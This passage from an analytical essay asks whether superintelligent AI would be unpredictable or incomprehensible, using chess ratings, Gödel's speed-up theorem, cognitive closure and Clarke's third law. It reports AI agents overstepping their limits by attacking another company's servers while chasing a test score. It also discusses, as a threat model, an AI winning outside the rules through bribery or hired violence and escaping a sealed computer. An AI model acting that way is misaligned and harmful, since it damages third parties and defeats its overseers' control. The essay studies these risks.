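So many minds might not achieve proportionally more. In the discussion below the reading guide, one commenter points out that the world now has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as in Mozart's day, but not a thousand Mozarts. By his own unpublished count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He thinks the limit is attention, because scientists cannot be aware of most of what their colleagues produce. Another commenter, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), replies that the easy discoveries have already been made. The early graphene experiment that won a Nobel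 prize was fairly simple, but a few years later a publishable one required a flawless stack of several layers.

If attention is the limit, most of the work on Bostrom's planet would go unread even by its own inhabitants. None of them has to be cleverer than a person on Earth or understand all of the work. Something like this is already true of us. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that human intelligence is mainly collective, because language and science are the work of many people over many generations, and that measuring AI against one person is therefore misleading. The article adds that AI systems work in isolation. But whether they do depends on how people set them up, and programmers can connect as many copies as they can afford to run.

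Comparing a collective superintelligence with one person exaggerates the gap. People could divide its output among themselves, as they already do with mathematics, if someone can understand each part separately.

### Dogs, ants and chimpanzees

People have reason to think they couldn't understand an AI only if its thinking is qualitatively better than theirs. The usual argument for such a gap is a comparison with animals. In Vinge's example, a dog could think for a thousand years without reaching a human insight. According to Reason (2007), he thought humans would be to a superhuman intelligence what ants are to us. Bostrom uses elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. Ants and chimpanzees differ so much in intelligence that the choice of animal is clearly a figure of speech rather than an estimate of the gap.

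The comparison shows that some minds can never understand certain things, however much time they have, and that speed and numbers aren't enough for understanding. Bostrom points out that whales probably have more raw computing power than we do, and that ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet neither has anything like physics.

But nobody can explain anything to the dog, whereas people can define a new word, use it to define another, and write both down for later. This use of language may be the last big step a mind can take, or there may be another just as big. Bostrom supports the second possibility by pointing to people who lack one specific ability, such as those born unable to recognise simple tunes. They are otherwise normal, so the ability must depend on special circuits in the brain, and there could be other useful circuits that no human has. This seems right, but we might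 still be able to understand what such circuits do. A person who can't recognise a tune can still read the score, learn the physics of sound and explain why the harmony resolves. She would miss the experience and find it hard to compose, but unlike the dog, she could understand an explanation of music.

Foresight Institute answers the comparison more directly by quoting von Neumann's idea that complexity has a critical size. Below that size, machines that build other machines produce ever simpler ones, and above it they can produce ever more complex ones. If there is only one such threshold for minds, dogs are below it and people and AIs are both above it, so the comparison fails. The comparison may hold if there are several thresholds, but people know of at most one, because they have never met a mind that is past a second.

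### Cognitive closure

*Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, a 1989 paper by the philosopher Colin McGinn, introduces the idea of cognitive closure. Roughly, a type of mind is closed to certain properties or theories if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp them. A monkey may be able to grasp something that a rat cannot, so a property can be closed to one type of mind without being mysterious in itself.

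McGinn thought that people cannot understand whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We know about consciousness through introspection, which gives us no information about brain tissue, and we know about brain tissue through perception, which shows us things in space and never an experience. He argued that inference doesn't help, because people explain what they perceive in terms of more things of the same general kind. We could therefore never grasp the property that connects the two, even if it is perfectly natural and another kind of mind would find it simple.

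The argument about inference is the weakest part. Physicists have formed the concepts of curved spacetime and quantum states, which don't closely resemble anything people perceive. They did so through mathematics, building on structures they could define even when they couldn't picture them. McGinn could answer that these concepts still describe how things are arranged and how they change, and that consciousness needs something else. That may be so, but then his argument is about consciousness in particular, and it would not show that people are unable to understand an AI's design for a battery or its proof of a theorem.

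The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that animals are a poor model for closure because they don't understand the questions either. A monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, whereas people are at least puzzled by consciousness. People may still never find the answer, since someone can understand a question and lack a concept that the answer requires. But Dennett's objection suggests that closure would be hard to notice, because the clearest cases would be subjects that never occurred to anyone. The problems people give an AI are usually not such cases, since people have already stated them.

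### Too much to hold in mind

A more modest case for a permanent gap starts from the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Psychologists' estimates of its capacity range from about four items to about seven. People get around this limit by writing things down and by grouping. An experienced programmer, for example, treats a thousand lines of code as one item called "the login system". Grouping works only if the parts are fairly independent. Bostrom expects the problems that stay out of reach for ordinary minds to be those with many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone can check separately.

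Suppose a device has 40 on/off switches, and whether it works depends on the exact combination, with no simpler rule behind it. A full description is a table with $2^{40}$ rows, about 1.1 trillion. A person reading one row per second, day and night, would need about 35,000 years. A mind a million times faster would need 13 days.

After the 13 days, however, the faster mind has only read the table. It can't explain why the device works in one setting and fails in another, because there is no explanation shorter than the table. Most tables of that size are like this. Counting the possible descriptions shows that fewer than one table in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than the table itself. If an AI found a solution like this, people wouldn't understand it, but neither would the AI, so the example doesn't show an intelligence gap.

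An intelligence gap would require a pattern that a larger mind can take in and a smaller one can't, such as thirty ideas that make sense only together and can't be grouped into the seven that the smaller mind can hold. Such patterns may well exist, but it is difficult to show that any given pattern is one of them, because someone may later find a better grouping. For example, long multiplication was a job for specialists when numbers were written in Roman numerals, until a better notation made it easy enough for children to learn.

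### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of a permanent gap. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can explain. He compares minds to computers. Early calculating machines could each do a few kinds of sum. Once engineers had built a machine that could run any program, later computers could be faster and have more memory, but they couldn't do any new kinds of computation. Deutsch thinks that a mind similarly either has the ability to create explanations or doesn't, and that an AI with this ability could be ahead of us only in speed and memory, which people can add to their own minds with computers or even pencil and paper.

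He also argues against the idea that part of the world is closed to us. If things we could never understand affected the things we study, he says, our explanations of what we study would be wrong or incomplete too, and we would be no better off than people who attribute everything to the gods. I think this goes too far if it is meant to rule out McGinn's kind of closure. An incomplete explanation can still be a good one, as it was for the engineers who built excellent steam engines before anyone understood heat.

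The objection also fits Deutsch's own view of progress, in which every explanation is incomplete and people keep replacing it with a better one.

An essay from the Foresight Institute reaches a similar conclusion by considering computation. It argues that a permanent gap would require an intelligence that runs on a computer but that no arrangement of intelligent humans could simulate, however fast they worked. No such intelligence exists, because people can carry out the steps of any program by hand. The essay adds that AIs will consist entirely of human ideas, so everything they ever think of will descend from ours.

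People could simulate a mind without understanding what it understands, though. In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols. Whatever this implies about computers, the man doesn't learn Chinese. A million clerks could likewise work through an AI's program step by step and arrive at its design for a reactor without any of them knowing why the reactor works. The argument from descent has a similar weakness. All human ideas come from people whose distant ancestors had no language and would not have understood those ideas.

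Deutsch's claim is about explanations, so it avoids the problem with the clerks. But it is a conjecture, and the analogy with computers doesn't prove it, because nobody has defined what a mind could explain as exactly as mathematicians have defined what a universal computer can compute. Some students also work hard at quantum mechanics and never understand it, which seems to count against the claim. Deutsch's defenders can blame poor teaching or a lack of interest, but this makes the claim difficult to test.

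### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Mathematics has an exact result about how much a better set of ideas can shorten an argument. A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel compared certain systems with stronger ones and found that the stronger system can make some proofs shorter by any amount one cares to name. Write $L_W(s)$ for the length of the shortest proof of a statement $s$ in the weaker system, and $L_S(s)$ for the length in the stronger one. For every function $f$ that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, there are statements provable in both systems for which

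$$L_W(s) > f(L_S(s)).$$

An example shows how this is possible. Peano arithmetic is a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. Let $N$ be a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros, and take this sentence:

*Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than N symbols.*

Gödel had found a way to express such sentences in arithmetic by giving each formula a number. If the sentence had a proof with fewer than $N$ symbols, Peano arithmetic could confirm that this proof exists and so also prove that the sentence is false, which would be a contradiction. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, the sentence has no proof that short and is therefore true.

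The sentence does have a longer proof, which goes through the finitely many strings with fewer than $N$ symbols and confirms that none of them proves the sentence. Nobody could write this proof down, because the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. But if we add one axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument in the previous paragraph becomes a proof of manageable length.

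The sentence is artificial, but the logician Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One concerns sequences of trees (branching diagrams) that grow by at most one point at a time. The number of symbols in its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least the value of a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below, but it has a short proof in a stronger system.

Greater speed makes little difference to a proof of $10^{100}$ steps, since a mind a million times faster than ours would still need as long as we would take for $10^{94}$. Someone with one more axiom may be able to prove in an afternoon what someone without it could not prove before the stars burn out, so Bostrom was right to distinguish quality of intelligence from speed. But the axiom is one short sentence, which the first person can tell the second. An explanation may be impossibly long only because the reader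 is missing an idea, and its length alone does not show that the reader couldn't understand that idea.

The theorem doesn't settle whether people could always understand the missing idea. In the example they can, and most mathematicians already believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But by another of Gödel's theorems, they can't prove this within Peano arithmetic, so they need some other reason to accept it as an axiom. Mathematicians disagree about some of the much stronger axioms that set theorists have proposed. An AI might offer a short proof from an axiom that people understand but have no good reason to believe.

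Readers can also check a three-line proof and still have no idea why the result is true, while a long proof may be easy to follow because each part has a clear purpose. Deutsch could use the theorem to illustrate progress, with people overcoming each obstacle by finding a new principle. McGinn could reply that some principles may need concepts we cannot form. The theorem is compatible with both views because it is about the number of symbols in a proof and involves no assumptions about minds.

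### In principle and in a lifetime

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "can understand". A solution is understandable in principle if a person with unlimited time, paper and patience could eventually explain why it works. It is understandable in a lifetime if a real person could do so, starting with the education people actually get and working for perhaps fifty years.

Foresight's claim that fast machine minds would understand nothing that people couldn't, "given enough centuries", is about the first meaning. Even if true, it is little help to someone who must decide next month whether to build the AI's reactor. The animal comparison and McGinn's argument are meant to show that people couldn't understand some things even in principle. That claim is much stronger and has much weaker support. Between the two is a large range of possible solutions that humanity could understand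 but no single person could, or that a person could understand only after two hundred years of study.

Deutsch would point out that these limits aren't fixed, since people may live longer and extend their memories with machines. But if a person needs a machine to hold most of the explanation, it is no longer obvious that the person is the one who understands it.

For the magic claim, it is enough that a solution would take longer than a human lifetime to understand. A solution that would take someone three hundred years to understand would be as opaque to everyone alive as one that humans could never understand. Shorter explanations, better notation and a division of labour could help with the first kind of solution but not the second.

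### Is there one ladder?

All this assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Riemer and Peter (2026), two University of Sydney professors, reject that assumption in *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity*. The Week quotes them as saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. They accept that AI systems work extremely fast, so they dispute a gap in quality, not in speed.

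Kelly (2017) made the same objection from evolution. He argued that every living species has an equally long line of successful ancestors, so bacteria are as highly evolved as we are. He also argued that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking. Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, interviews the philosopher Tim Crane, who goes further. Crane thinks "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, like "moral" or "rational", with no hidden quantity behind it for scientists to discover. He concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence or the Singularity.

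One can always construct a scale, however. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average success across all computable environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the agent's score in it, from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. On this scale, intelligence cannot grow to infinity as it did in the equations for a mathematical singularity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter therefore asks what an intelligence explosion would mean, and distinguishes it from a speed explosion. If a whole society of simulated minds kept speeding up along with its simulated world, its members would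 notice no change.

The objection has some force because Legg and Hutter's scale depends on its weights. Suppose a person scores 0.4 in mathematics and 0.9 in looking after a toddler, while an AI scores 0.9 and 0.1. With equal weights, the person is ahead by 0.65 to 0.5. If mathematics counts for 80 per cent, the AI is ahead by 0.74 to 0.5. Each ranking reflects the choice of weights as well as the two minds. In The Week, Bostrom describes current AI as a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day at the job, which would make it an uneven mind of this sort.

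If the AI were better at both tasks, it would be ahead however the tasks were weighted. The standard definition of superintelligence comes close to requiring this, so it hardly needs a single scale of intelligence. Crane's point about the word "intelligence" doesn't remove the problem either. He accepts that there are real questions about cognitive capacities, and we don't need to call anyone intelligent to ask whether people have the capacity to understand a certain proof. Kelly describes each kind of thinking as a continuum, which allows an AI to be far ahead of us on any one of them.

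An intelligence gap could exist in one domain and not in another. An AI might produce mathematics that no mathematician can understand in a lifetime and still be unable to run a nursery. But even a huge lead in performance does not by itself show a gap in understanding. Bats are far better than people at finding moths by sonar, yet people understand how they do it. Pocket calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, and their answers don't baffle anyone. Showing a gap in some domain would require a specific solution that the best people in that domain still could not explain after years of trying, with the AI's help.

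## Predicting the result without predicting the steps

People who call a superintelligence "beyond human comprehension" may mean that nobody could predict what it would do, or that nobody could understand what it had done. The first idea owes a lot to a problem Vinge had as a fiction writer. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists raise by linking it to a computer. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge tells this story in a passage reprinted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI.

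A novelist can partly get around the problem of writing a character smarter than himself. His detective can solve in a minute a crime that he spent months planning, and a character can win a chess game that he copied from a grandmaster. He can also report that the heroine proved a theorem without showing the steps of the proof. But he can't write out a proof that neither he nor anyone he could copy from would have thought of.

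In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable. In 1998, he confirmed that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he had meant by "singularity", and that he had never claimed that anything would become infinite.

The event horizon of a black hole is an odd image for the Singularity, because it blocks signals but doesn't stop physicists outside from predicting what happens inside. The essay *AI and the doomsday scenario* notes that anyone who crosses one will inevitably be torn apart, and that Roger Penrose received a Nobel Prize for the theorem behind this. Physicists can even calculate that in the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, the fall from the horizon to the centre would take at most about 28 hours, ignoring the black hole's spin. The claim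 that superintelligence would prevent prediction as well as observation needs a separate argument.

### Losing to a better chess player

The usual argument uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could have played as well as it did, by making the move they expected from it. Its programmers were weaker players than the program, so they couldn't foresee all its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would play well. Arbital calls this "Vingean uncertainty", in which people become less sure of an agent's particular actions and more sure of where those actions will lead. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky called it "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

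Chess ratings show how lopsided this balance can be. In the Elo system, a player who is $d$ rating points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Lead in points | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
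| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.1 |

A club player rated 800 points below his opponent should expect to lose at least 98 games in 100. Suppose he can guess three in ten of his opponent's moves, and a game lasts 40 moves. If the guesses are independent, his chance of guessing every move is $0.3^{40}$, or about one in $10^{21}$. Even if he could guess nine in ten, he would guess every move in less than 2 per cent of games. His prediction that he will lose could still be right even if he guessed all the moves wrong.

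A thought experiment on Arbital shows that his forecast of the result doesn't come from knowing something about the moves. You are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you assign a probability to each legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5 per cent. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are always the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue.

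The difference is in how you should interpret a surprising move. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably good for reasons you missed, and you should expect to do worse than you did before, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, and you should expect to do better. If you had unlimited time to work out every continuation, you could judge the move from the board alone. Since you don't, you have to judge it partly by who made it.

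### What the proof of unpredictability covers

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turned the chess argument into a short proof. A person who could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

The proof rules out predicting every decision but allows predicting many of them. When your opponent takes your queen and you can take his in return, an ordinary player can guess your next move. The proof also assumes that the person predicting works unaided. Someone with a second copy of the program could run it from the same position to see its next move, provided nothing in it was random. That wouldn't make her a better player, because the copy would be computing the moves. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance,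 and he distinguishes unpredictability from incomprehensibility.

People can often understand a solution they couldn't have predicted. A chess player who couldn't have found a winning move can often see why it won once someone plays the next few moves for him. Prediction can also fail when understanding is complete. Physicists completely understand a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), but they can't say where it will be a few minutes after a hard push. The argument from chess therefore gives no reason to believe premise 4, that people could not understand a superintelligence's solutions even after being shown them.

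### Goals and ratings

The club player can forecast his defeat because he knows what his opponent wants. If the opponent were a teacher who likes to let beginners win, the same rating would predict the opposite result. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people know an AI's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Even if we are sure that a very capable AI will achieve such a goal, we still know almost nothing about what the world will look like afterwards.

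Even a precise goal can be reached in many ways, and most of them have side effects that people would not want. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to do well on a test. Someone could easily have predicted that they would try to do well without predicting that this would involve another company's servers. People often care about the steps as much as the result, unlike the loser of a chess game, who has no reason to care which moves beat him.

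The second requirement is a basis for rating the agent's ability. Elo ratings come from past games and link players through chains of opponents, so the club player can know how far behind the champion he is without ever having played him. The method can't precisely rate an agent with no near-equals. If a machine beats the world's best players 100 times in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that it is at least about 600 points ahead (ignoring draws), but we can't tell whether its lead is 700 points or 7,000. The size of the lead hardly affects the forecast for the next game, though it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what else the machine could do.

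A rating also applies only to the activity in which it was earned. A machine's lead at chess doesn't imply that it will design a working reactor. Predicting success at a new kind of task requires other evidence, such as results on easier tasks of the same kind.

Sometimes people can predict things about an agent without knowing its goal. In an Arbital thought experiment, we find a giant alien machine. We could guess from its metal pipes that something has to keep its shape, and from its superconducting cables that it moves electrical energy efficiently, even if we didn't know what the energy was for. The idea is that agents with very different goals need many of the same resources, such as energy and materials. People can therefore predict that a superintelligence would probably want resources, but not what it would build with them.

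### Noughts and crosses, and richer games

The chess argument fails for games that are simple enough. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2015, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do. No agent is uncontainable in this sense at noughts and crosses. There are 255,168 possible games, and an ordinary child can learn never to lose, so even the most intelligent opponent can do no better than draw against that child.

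Draughts has fixed rules and a closed board, but a strong program still surprises people who play it. The game has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions, far too many for anyone to hold in mind. Yet in 2007 computer scientists proved, with a calculation that ran for years, that two perfect players always draw. So anyone can predict the result of a game between perfect players with certainty, even though hardly anyone can predict the moves.

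Whether an agent is containable depends on the agent, the observer and the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a beginner, who can't imagine everything it might play. It is easily containable in the wider world, because the beginner knows it will only play chess.

A more general agent might also win by going outside the rules of the game. Alignment Forum's *real is rich* lists ways to win a real-world game of chess, such as annoying the opponent, offering him sweets to lose, drugging him, swapping pieces while he looks away and bribing the referee. None of these is in the rules, and even a complete understanding of chess would not help anyone foresee them. The article calls such a domain rich because almost everything in it is connected to something else, and argues that nearly all real problems are in rich domains. Arbital gives an extreme example in which even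 noughts and crosses is no longer safe, because the machine can get a message out and pay someone to punch its opponent.

In a rich domain, the hardest predictions to defend are therefore about what an agent cannot do. Predicting that it will win requires only that one route exist, while predicting that it can't escape from a sealed computer requires ruling out every route, including those nobody has thought of. LessWrong's *strong uncontainability* leaves open how confident anyone could justifiably be about such a seal, and whether the answer is nearer 20 or 80 per cent.

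But an agent can surprise people without being smarter than they are. It may be worse overall but search where people don't look. According to Arbital, most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are of this kind. One surprising solution is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence gap. A long run of surprising solutions that work is much better evidence, for the same reason as with RandomBlue.

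### When the observer lacks the facts

In the cases so far, people failed to foresee a strategy because they didn't think of it, but they might also fail to recognise a good strategy when somebody shows it to them. By LessWrong's definition, an agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use strategies that depend on parts of the world its observers can't yet model. Even if the observers knew the exact strategy, they would not expect it to work until someone told them further facts. The standard example is a medieval person looking at the design of an air conditioner.

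Strong uncontainability comes closer to a failure of understanding, but by definition the observers would understand if they were told the missing facts. It depends on knowledge, so it can exist between people of equal intelligence, as it does between people of the tenth century and the twentieth. Under cognitive closure, no explanation would help. LessWrong lists as a separate, unanswered question whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them.

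The main argument for expecting strong uncontainability is that earlier generations were wrong about which laws govern the world, and it would be a coincidence if ours were the first to know them all. The main argument against it is that people know some domains very well. LessWrong's example is that no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

That example can support either side. A chemist in 1850 could have said confidently that nobody would ever make gold from another metal. He would have been right about chemical reactions, but physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold in nuclear reactions, which he could not have imagined. He knew enough to rule out one method, but he would have wrongly concluded that the result was impossible. People who say a superintelligence can't achieve a certain result risk the same mistake, though their claim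 is safer if they say only that certain methods won't achieve it.

### Can nothing be said about what comes after?

If nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity, much of what people say about it must be discarded. The same 1993 essay that describes the opaque wall also forecasts that the new minds will communicate far faster than speech allows, that pieces of a self may be copied and merged, and that machines of roughly human ability will do the humbler jobs. In a September 1998 message in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) admitted that he had no business speculating, then ranked several scenarios by likelihood. He ranked a very fast transition first and a future without a Singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software, second.

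Someone who thinks the Singularity is an opaque horizon can still predict when it will come, just as one can know when a road enters a tunnel without knowing what is in the tunnel. But they can't consistently claim that "the AI's solutions will look like magic to us," because that is a forecast about life after the Singularity.

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge answered with a milder claim, that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He still leaned towards the stronger claim that it would be unknowable, but said he had no "killer argument" for it. He also thought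 that if the transition came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death, which implies that people could learn something from it.

In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) took this as an admission that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought the remaining disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that the world a billion years from now is very hard to imagine. Vinge expected comparable changes within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson saw no good argument for that speed.

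The Foresight Institute essay on whether AIs would be smarter or just faster argues that people could only ever grasp the distant future in broad generalities, with or without AI, and that AI would only change when developments happen. If that is right, the horizon lies a certain amount of progress ahead of us, and faster progress brings it closer in time. Nobody concluded that people in 1900 faced an event horizon, though they could no more have described the internet than we can describe the technology of 2150.

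#### Constraints from economics and physics

Hanson later wrote an essay on the economics of the Singularity, which he treated as a third great change after farming and industry. Each of those sharply sped up economic growth. Another jump of similar size would cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. Hanson said his editors had made the published opening bolder than his last draft, which said only that such a change "may" come. Vinge credited the essay with "spectacular insights", though he noted that weirdness leaks into the later part.

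Two earlier jumps are a very small sample for predicting the size of a third. The economic approach also assumes that many agents own things, trade and compete. Bostrom made this assumption explicit in a 1998 comment that Yampolskiy quotes. He expected economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of several competing superintelligences, but suspected that there might be only one, which would have nobody to trade with. For that case he proposed looking at its builders' values, because a very powerful agent will make the world fit its values. As in the chess example, he infers the result from the agent's goal and ability. The inference fails if the AI has different values from the ones its builders intended.

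Physics sets firmer limits on what an AI could do. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also took part in the debate, thought it "ridiculous" to say that people can make no useful predictions, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude. If nothing travels faster than light, for example, no intelligence can get a message to Mars in under three minutes, or a probe to the nearest star in under four years. New physics could in principle overturn this. One weak reason to doubt that it will, mentioned on LessWrong, is that we see no sign of visitors from elsewhere, and their absence would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible. These limits are less interesting, though, because an AI could change almost everything about human life without approaching the speed of light.

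Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of posts from the debate, contains perhaps the most modest defence of prediction. The programmer Hal Finney considered the idea that a superhuman mind would be as far above us as we are above insects. He pointed out that insects predict people rather well in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies flee from large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside us for thousands of years. We might likewise predict simple things about superhuman minds without understanding them.

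The comparison works, but it offers limited reassurance. The cockroach's expectations hold until someone invents a new insecticide, which nothing in its experience could have warned it about. Its predictions fail when people do something new that depends on facts it lacks, which is strong uncontainability from the less intelligent party's point of view. Simple forecasts about a superintelligence could be reliable for years and then fail in the same way.

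### Could anyone date the horizon?

Bostrom correctly remarked in 2026 that a person falling into a black hole would notice nothing at the event horizon. *AI and the doomsday scenario* makes the same point, and adds that the person learns of the black hole only long after the point of no return. It also reports that Elon Musk has repeatedly said we are now on "the event horizon of the singularity", but if the comparison holds, he has no way of knowing that. In 1998 Vinge allowed for a Singularity that is "not recognizable", and listed it together with the possibility that no Singularity happens at all.

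Even outside observers can't say exactly where a black hole's event horizon is today without knowing the black hole's whole future. Physicists define the horizon by which light rays will ever escape, and that depends on everything that falls in later. If the Singularity were like this, people living through it couldn't date it, though historians might be able to later.

A loss of prediction ought to be easier to detect than a real event horizon, because people can check forecasts against what happens. Suppose forecasters give probabilities each January for a few hundred questions about the coming year. If their answers stop beating simple guesses based on past frequencies, people may have lost some ability to predict. They would find this out a year late, and would first have to rule out other explanations, such as worse forecasters or harder questions. The loss would not affect every subject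 at once. Daily movements in share prices have been close to unpredictable for as long as people have studied them, whereas people will probably be able to predict eclipses whatever AI does.

Whether people can predict a more capable agent also depends on what they are trying to predict. Centuries before computers existed, ordinary chess players already couldn't foresee a master's moves, though they could foresee that the master would win. In some fields, people may be able to keep predicting results in this way indefinitely.

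A prediction horizon that always lies ten years ahead is never reached, so the Singularity can be an event only if the horizon gets closer. Suppose people can foresee the AI's abilities three versions ahead on the schedule of halving cycles described earlier. When version 1 comes out in month 12, they can see 10.5 months into the future. By version 3 this has shrunk to about 2.6 months, and by version 6 to 10 days. It would reach zero only in month 24, and real cycles would stop shrinking before then. Because foresight shrinks gradually, dating the Singularity requires choosing a limit below which it counts as none. With a limit of three months, the Singularity would fall between versions 2 and 3, and with a limit of two weeks, between versions 5 and 6.

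## When a solution would look like magic

According to premise 5, if an AI gives people a solution that works but that they can't understand, it will look like magic to them. People who make this claim often quote the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose third law reads, "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic."

Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, a 1962 book about the limits of prediction, originally had only one named law, about elderly scientists who declare things impossible. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Clarke's Laws*, the third law first appeared in a letter to *Science* in January 1968, and Clarke added it to the book's 1973 revision. The idea is much older, and the University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* quotes Roger Bacon's thirteenth-century remark that unlearned people take many secrets of art and nature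 for magic.

Bacon mentioned the observer, and Clarke's law also depends on one, because a machine that baffles one person may be ordinary to another. In Mark Twain's novel *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*, a nineteenth-century engineer passes for a wizard by using technology that Twain's readers understood. The law describes only how a technology looks to someone, so we can't infer from it what the technology is or can do.

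Clarke's law also doesn't define "sufficiently advanced". Barry Gehm's well-known corollary, that any technology distinguishable from magic is insufficiently advanced, is logically equivalent to the law but makes this weakness easier to see. If "sufficiently advanced" just means "advanced enough to look like magic", the law is true by definition and no technology could be a counterexample.

### Is failing to understand enough?

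A technology is indistinguishable from magic only to an observer who thinks magic is possible. People who own a telephone can assume that somebody else knows how it works. For about seventy years nobody knew how aspirin relieves pain, but doctors and patients still assumed it had a chemical explanation that somebody would find.

In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks imagines handing Isaac Newton an iPhone in the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge. The phone plays a film of the English countryside and some church music, then shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton was very interested in the occult and never separated chemistry from alchemy, so Brooks thinks Newton could not have told the phone from an occult object. A physicist who received an equally baffling device from an AI today would more likely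 conclude that she was missing some physics.

Taken literally, then, premise 5 is probably false for most people now. In a looser sense, it means the solution would baffle us as much as magic would, which adds very little to premise 4, that people could not understand the solution.

### Four meanings of the word

Gizmodo's *Technology isn't Magic* argues that Clarke's law is wrong for most definitions of magic. People who discuss AI use the word for at least four different things, each of which ends in a different way.

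| What "magic" means | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| An effect whose mechanism is hidden | A card trick | Showing the audience how it is done |
| An effect whose mechanism people can see but do not grasp | The plan of an air conditioner in the eleventh century | Teaching them what they are missing |
| An effect that people thought impossible | A nuclear explosion, to a physicist in 1890 | Demonstrating it |
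| An effect that people get merely by asking for it | A spell | Nothing, so long as asking still works |

One effect can be magic in several of these senses. A demonstration would have convinced the physicist of 1890 that the explosion was possible, but he still wouldn't have known how it worked. Getting something by asking doesn't depend on ignorance, since even the engineer who designed a lift presses a button to reach the tenth floor. Premise 5 depends on the sense in which people can see the mechanism but don't understand it, and they must still not understand it when someone tries to teach them.

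The newsletter writer Alberto Romero used the word "magic" in October 2026, in *Audience at a Magic Show*. OpenAI had just published more than 300 solutions to mathematical problems, at various stages of verification. The OpenAI researcher roon urged people not to "be reduced to the status of audience at a magic show", because these mysteries were theirs to grasp. In roon's view, the magic is a hidden mechanism that people can understand if they make the effort.

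Romero doubts that mathematicians can understand these results. He admits that he couldn't have followed them even if a human had found them, and that has been true of such work all his life. But he finds it weird that the mathematicians he used to look up to are now in the same position. He gives three reasons for his doubt: the amount of material, the speed at which it arrived and its complexity. The amount and the speed create a backlog. Only the complexity could leave experts with a proof they can't grasp, and he describes it as "bordering on the limits" of what the best people can do, which still puts it within their reach.

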